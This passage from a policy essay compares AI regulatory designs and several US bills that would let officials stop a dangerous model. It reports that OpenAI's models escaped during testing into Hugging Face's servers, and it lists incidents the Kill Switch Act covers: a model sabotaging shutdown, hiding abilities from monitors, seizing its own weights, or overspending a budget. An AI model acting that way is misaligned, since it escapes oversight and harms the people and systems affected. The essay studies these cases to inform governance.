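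A regulator that can both revise a trigger and issue orders against individual models may be tempted to revise the trigger when an order would work better. Suppose California's trigger is 50, and officials lower it to 40 in May because one developer has reported 43. The new trigger applies to every developer, though officials chose it to settle one case. If they rush the change, other developers lose the predictability that justified having a rule, and if they wait for public comments, the danger may grow in the meantime. Officials could instead issue an order against that one model and revise the trigger at the next review, which would address the danger quickly and still give other developers a say in the rule.

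How officials use the two powers can also show whether the threshold needs revising. It is probably too high if they have to issue three orders in a year against models below it, and probably too low or measuring the wrong thing if they repeatedly excuse models above it.

### A ladder for a model that keeps improving

A legislature could combine these designs. The following steps for the California developer are illustrative.

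| Networks taken over, out of 100 | What the law requires | How officials may depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Officials review the model within 14 days and write down their conclusion | They may not skip the review |
| 35 | The developer keeps the model off outside networks | They give written reasons, which lapse after 30 days |
| 50 | The developer suspends all outside use for 60 days | They give written reasons, and a second agency agrees |

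The March count of 28 would lead to a review, the April count of 43 to a restriction, and the expected May count of 66 to a suspension. Officials could overrule the last two steps, but only with a signed decision.

The lowest step, at 20, requires only a review, so a false alarm takes up some of the developer's staff time but its model keeps running. The legislature can therefore set the number low enough to catch most dangers early. The EU's qualified alerts work in a similar way, except that the Commission does not have to respond to them. The risk is that if most reviews find nothing, officials might easily start copying last month's conclusion.

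Requiring officials to sign an explanation for not acting gives them more to lose if they miss a danger, because the explanation makes the mistake easier to trace to them. In the earlier example, this would lower the chance of danger at which the official acts from 33% to as little as 20%. Bank regulators face similar scrutiny after a bank fails. If the failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must normally report within six months on why the loss occurred and how the regulator had supervised the bank. But requiring reasons for inaction may lead officials to issue doubtful orders simply because an order is easier to defend than a refusal.

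Milder remedies can bring the first action forward, but they can also delay the decisive one. Suppose the restriction at 35 brings the same official only a tenth of the blame of a full suspension if the alarm is false, but prevents only half of the harm if the danger is real. With her other losses unchanged, she imposes the restriction once the chance of danger passes about 9%, well below the 33% at which she would otherwise have suspended. But she now waits until the chance passes 47% to order a suspension, because the restriction already covers part of her risk.

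The banking statute partly addresses this, since a bank that fails to carry out its plan faces stricter treatment whatever its capital. An AI law could likewise require the suspension if the developer has not shown by a set date that the restriction is working. The off-ramp that FSOC proposed in March also sets a deadline, but leaves the next step to FSOC's discretion.

Danger can also rise too quickly for officials to climb the ladder one step at a time. About 65% of the failed banks that GAO reviewed went past the middle examination rating, 3 out of 5, within a single quarter. A new AI model may likewise score 60 on its first test. The law should then immediately impose the step that matches the score, without making officials try the milder ones first.

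Expiry dates limit mistakes that officials would otherwise leave in place. EPA's emergency pesticide orders lapse after 90 days unless it has begun cancellation, so a neglected case ends with the product back on sale. In prompt corrective action, the decision to leave the bank open lapses, so a neglected case is supposed to end in closure. A legislature writing an AI law has to choose whether the restriction or the permission should lapse when officials are busy or divided. Letting the restriction lapse seems reasonable for a model whose mistakes its developer can reverse. If the danger is the theft of the model's files, the permission to continue should lapse instead.

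| Design | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator that requires only a review | Missed dangers that nobody examined | Missed dangers, if reviews become routine |
| Written reasons for not acting | Missed dangers | False alarms, from defensive orders |
| Graduated remedies | The cost of false alarms, and delay before the first action | Missed dangers, if officials stop at a mild remedy |
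| Orders that expire | False alarms that last too long | Missed dangers, if an order lapses through neglect |
| Permissions that expire | Missed dangers that last too long | False alarms, if officials fail to renew a sound permission |
| Scheduled revision | Both errors, when they come from an outdated rule | Either error, if officials put off urgent changes until the next review |

### Who proposes these designs for AI

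Arnold and Bernardo recommend periodic reviews, lighter duties for some developers, and exemptions that can be temporary. A model could qualify for an exemption after months of use without materially contributing to a particular risk. The moving thresholds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* are another form of planned revision.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes the broadest case for flexible powers. It argues that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the ability to regulate it well later. The argument assumes that AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what risks and benefits it will bring. It also assumes that such a technology will need some government oversight and that building a competent regulator takes years. If so, governments that waited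 for proof of danger would have too little time to prepare.

Winter and Bullock's recommendations, listed in a preview of the essay, include powers to gather information, protection for whistleblowers, government testing before release, and definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on companies. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the expense.

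They oppose writing detailed rules now because governments have predicted technology poorly and rules are hard to undo. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. This is a fair objection to a rigid threshold, but a weaker one to a rule with a review date or a restriction that expires after 60 days.

The claim that the burdens are negligible is plausible for reporting and testing, but less convincing for a broad power to intervene, which can affect companies before officials use it. Like the oil companies in Kydland and Prescott's example, a developer that knows officials can stop its model on flexible grounds may delay a useful product or raise less money.

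Flexible powers also help only if officials use them when they are needed. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate when it becomes clear that regulation is needed, but people can disagree for a long time about whether that has happened. A power can also go unused because nobody raises the question, as happened with FSOC's designations committee. A mandatory review at a low count would fit their strategy well, since it would restrict no one and regularly require officials to decide whether regulation was now needed.

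## US bills that would let officials stop an AI model

Several proposals in Congress would let officials stop a dangerous AI model without relying on export law, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026. None had become law as of December 4. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have the majority.

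The proposals differ most in what officials must show before they act. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after something has gone wrong. Under a draft that Anthropic gave to lawmakers, officials would have to convince a judge that a disaster was imminent. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until officials approved it. The table draws on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and, for the other proposals, on sponsors' summaries and press reports, mainly *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

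| Proposal | Finding that permits action | Who decides | What they may order | When the company is heard | Must officials act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Any proportionate step, up to a shutdown | It may petition within 48 hours after the order, and the Secretary has 5 days to answer | No |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A block on release or use | In court, before the order | No, but outside evaluators must report such a risk |
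| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A serious and immediate danger, or an unacceptably dangerous model before release | The Commerce Secretary | A halt, or a block on release | Sponsors promise due process but give no deadline | Apparently not |
| MONITOR Act | None, because release requires approval | A new regulator in Commerce | Refusal of approval | No deadline reported | Inaction keeps the model off the market |
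| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The model is dangerous | A new regulator in Commerce | A block on the model | No deadline reported | Apparently not |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The model is superintelligent, or is "advanced" and has no permit | Congress sets the ban, and a new AI secretary defines "advanced" | Refusal of a permit, with prison for the worst offenders | No deadline reported | The ban would apply without an official's decision |

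### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced this bill on July 23, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to shut their models down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to use that ability after any of four kinds of incident:

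- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million requires actual harm. The bill's examples of loss of control include a model changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but other cases could qualify. Read literally, the definition covers a shopping assistant that exceeds its budget to buy its user a better laptop. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials probably could not shut down a whole model over an incident that minor, but they could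 easily find an incident to act on if a model often misbehaved. They could not act against a model that always obeyed, even if it was very good at hacking.

The sponsors describe the power more broadly than the bill's text supports. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a solution to both the Hugging Face breach and the problems behind the June order. One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says it would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill uses that phrase only when discussing the shutdown tools companies should have. Officials could issue an order under the bill only after an incident "has occurred", but the June order followed only a report of a bypass.

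It is less clear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped. The government could argue that a model inside another company's servers is no longer in a test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

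Congress could fix both problems by reusing wording from elsewhere in the bill, which lets the Attorney General go to court over a violation that "is about to occur". The same wording in the emergency power would let officials act before an incident, although they would have to prove that one was about to occur.

The company would get an answer to its petition within about a week of the order, much sooner than Anthropic regained full access to its market in June. But the secretary who issued the order would decide the petition, and a lack of response would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Meanwhile the order would stay in force, and after notice and a hearing, the company could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying it. Over 18 days, the length of the June controls, that would come to as much as $360 million.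 Failing to maintain a shutdown mechanism could cost $2 million a day.

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a compulsory kill switch would itself be a security vulnerability. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit that access. Attackers might similarly use the switch to disable AI systems that banks and power grids depend on. The piece also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if Washington can have it switched off.

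The comparison is weak for models that run on their developer's own servers. Developers can already switch these off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, and under the bill they would still control the switch. The comparison is more convincing for copies on customers' machines, which a developer could shut down only through a remote connection that attackers might also use. The bill partly accounts for this danger by directing officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup system. On the commercial worry, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers who can stop their models will win customers from those who cannot. Foreign buyers have reason to worry even without the bill, because the June order cut them off under existing law.

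CyberScoop's piece also objects that CISA would have too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. They are poor measures, but the bill uses them only to decide which companies it covers, namely those earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. CISA would have to update these definitions every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also determine which incidents count, but the bill already lists them. The bill's vague definition of loss of control is the greater source of discretion.

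The general idea has support in both parties. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill this year. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". In September Senator John Kennedy, also a Republican, planned his own kill switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote.

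### Anthropic's draft

*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers and Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must plan for, but the draft would make them a condition for blocking a model.

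Independent evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models and have to report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then have to take its case to a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend the model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

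Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since a judge found in August that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the company's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The judge would consider the harm of an order only after finding a risk of disaster, which makes the test less one-sided. But if the disaster was unlikely, the instruction to consider only the harm of an order could still decide the case.

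The evaluators are another weak point. They could certify themselves and accept payment from developers, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, which would make reports of imminent risk less likely. The draft would also prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators or defining a safe model. Because it would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could correct a mistake.

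Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### Whether officials can prove a forecast of harm

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as taking over 50 of 100 simulated networks, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. Anthropic's draft instead uses a harm threshold, which depends on how much damage might follow. The Kill Switch Act also includes a harm threshold, but it applies only after the damage has happened. Officials could then prove the damage from records, but it would be too late to prevent it.

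A harm threshold has an advantage over a capability threshold because it takes account of safeguards and users. It could exempt a powerful model that only a few trusted engineers can access and cover a weaker one that criminals use freely. But to apply it before any harm occurs, officials have to estimate every step between the model's capability and the harm.

Suppose officials estimate that over the next month there is a 30% chance that criminals will get past a model's safeguards, a 20% chance that they will then attack a large enough target, a 50% chance that the attack will succeed, and a 10% chance that a successful attack will cause $1 billion of damage. Together these give a 0.3% chance of that damage. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the true chance could be from about 0.02% to 4.8%, and the expected damage between about $190,000 and $48 million.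 If blocking the model for that month cost $10 million, a judge could reasonably decide either way.

Officials cannot prove in advance that a disaster will happen, but the law often requires them to prove only a probability. In the phenformin case, the judge accepted an estimate of 4 to 60 deaths a month, a fifteenfold range. The range in this example is more than 250-fold. Phenformin was also killing people even on the lowest estimate, whereas the highest estimate here still leaves a 95% chance of no disaster.

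The word "imminent" adds to the difficulty. In pesticide law, its meaning depends on how long ordinary proceedings take. Anthropic's draft, as reported, has no slower procedure, so a judge might use the everyday meaning and require a crisis.

Officials could narrow the range by having testers attack the safeguards and by checking the developer's records for attempts at misuse. Congress could also require officials to prove less. If a model can take over most networks and testers can get past its safeguards, a law could presume that serious harm is likely unless the developer shows otherwise. Officials would then have to prove only things they can test. This would cause more false alarms, since many models that criminals could misuse never cause a disaster.

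### Approval, standards and a ban

The SAFE AI Act would combine an emergency power with permanent supervision. Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on November 19. Jacobs describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She argues that no industry should police itself, while Maloy stresses that companies would get clear rules. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

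Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the new proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The government's testing center, CAISI, could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. The main drawback is that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

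Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Under this kind of licensing system, a model stays off the market while officials decide, whereas under an emergency power it stays on the market. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That could be an improvement if the law included published criteria and a right to appeal. Without them, it would give officials more power to favor some companies and punish others.

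The FRONTIER Act began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the shorter FRONTIER Act in July. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that the bill included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

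In November Trahan released a revision that leaves stronger state laws in place. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. In July he had promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revision has no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still have to guess what officials consider dangerous.

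Three senior senators, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, have also discussed letting the government block unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the senators had not published a text or decided how much power the government would have.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses a capability threshold written as a standard. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Officials would have to decide what counts as "a broad range", but they would not have to forecast any harm. Leading models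 already outperform most people on many tests, so a prosecutor might argue that some of them qualify today.

The bill would also pause the development of "advanced" AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, after which developers would need permits. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counts as advanced and could change the definition as the technology improved. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison, so a changing definition is a serious problem for developers trying to obey the law. The sponsors respond in Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that companies must not build machines that humans cannot control.

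### One rising count under six proposals

The hypothetical California developer is large enough for all six proposals to cover it and already sells access to its model. The count is 43 in April and will probably reach 66 in May. The model has never disobeyed anyone or harmed a real network.

Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could not issue an order in either month. The company would have to keep a working shutdown mechanism, which would save time later. If the model then broke into a real network against its instructions, officials could order a shutdown the same day, even if the model had done no damage. But the bill sets no deadline for deciding whether an incident has occurred, so officials could leave the report unanswered.

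Anthropic's draft would let Commerce try to stop the model in April, but the count is weak evidence of whether an attack is imminent, so Commerce would probably lose unless it could also show that the safeguards were weak and that criminals were trying to get past them. Commerce might also learn of the problem too late, because an evaluator who examined the model in January, when the count was 11, might not return before the count reached 66.

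The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would raise much the same question, though with a lower threshold. Commerce could plausibly call the danger serious in April, and the company would dispute whether it was immediate. Once the rest of the law applied, government evaluators inside the company would see each count as it came in, and CAISI could have the company limit the growth itself. The effect of such a limit would depend heavily on what it measured. The count rose by 6, 11 and then 15 networks a month, so a limit of 10 a month would have applied in March. The model's success rate on individual steps rose by only four percentage points each month, so a limit of five points would never have applied.

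Under the MONITOR Act, officials could have refused to approve the model before its release. If they approved it in January at 11, that license would still cover the model at 66 in April, unless each monthly improvement needed new approval. The developer would then need 12 decisions a year, and a slow regulator could delay harmless updates as well as dangerous ones.

The revised FRONTIER Act would let officials block the model if they judged it dangerous, but it would give them no federal standard to compare the count of 43 with. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a model that is skilled at hacking but otherwise ordinary would probably not qualify as superintelligent. That Act's pause would still stop the developer from improving the model if the new secretary's definition of "advanced" covered it. The same would have been true in January, when the count was 11.
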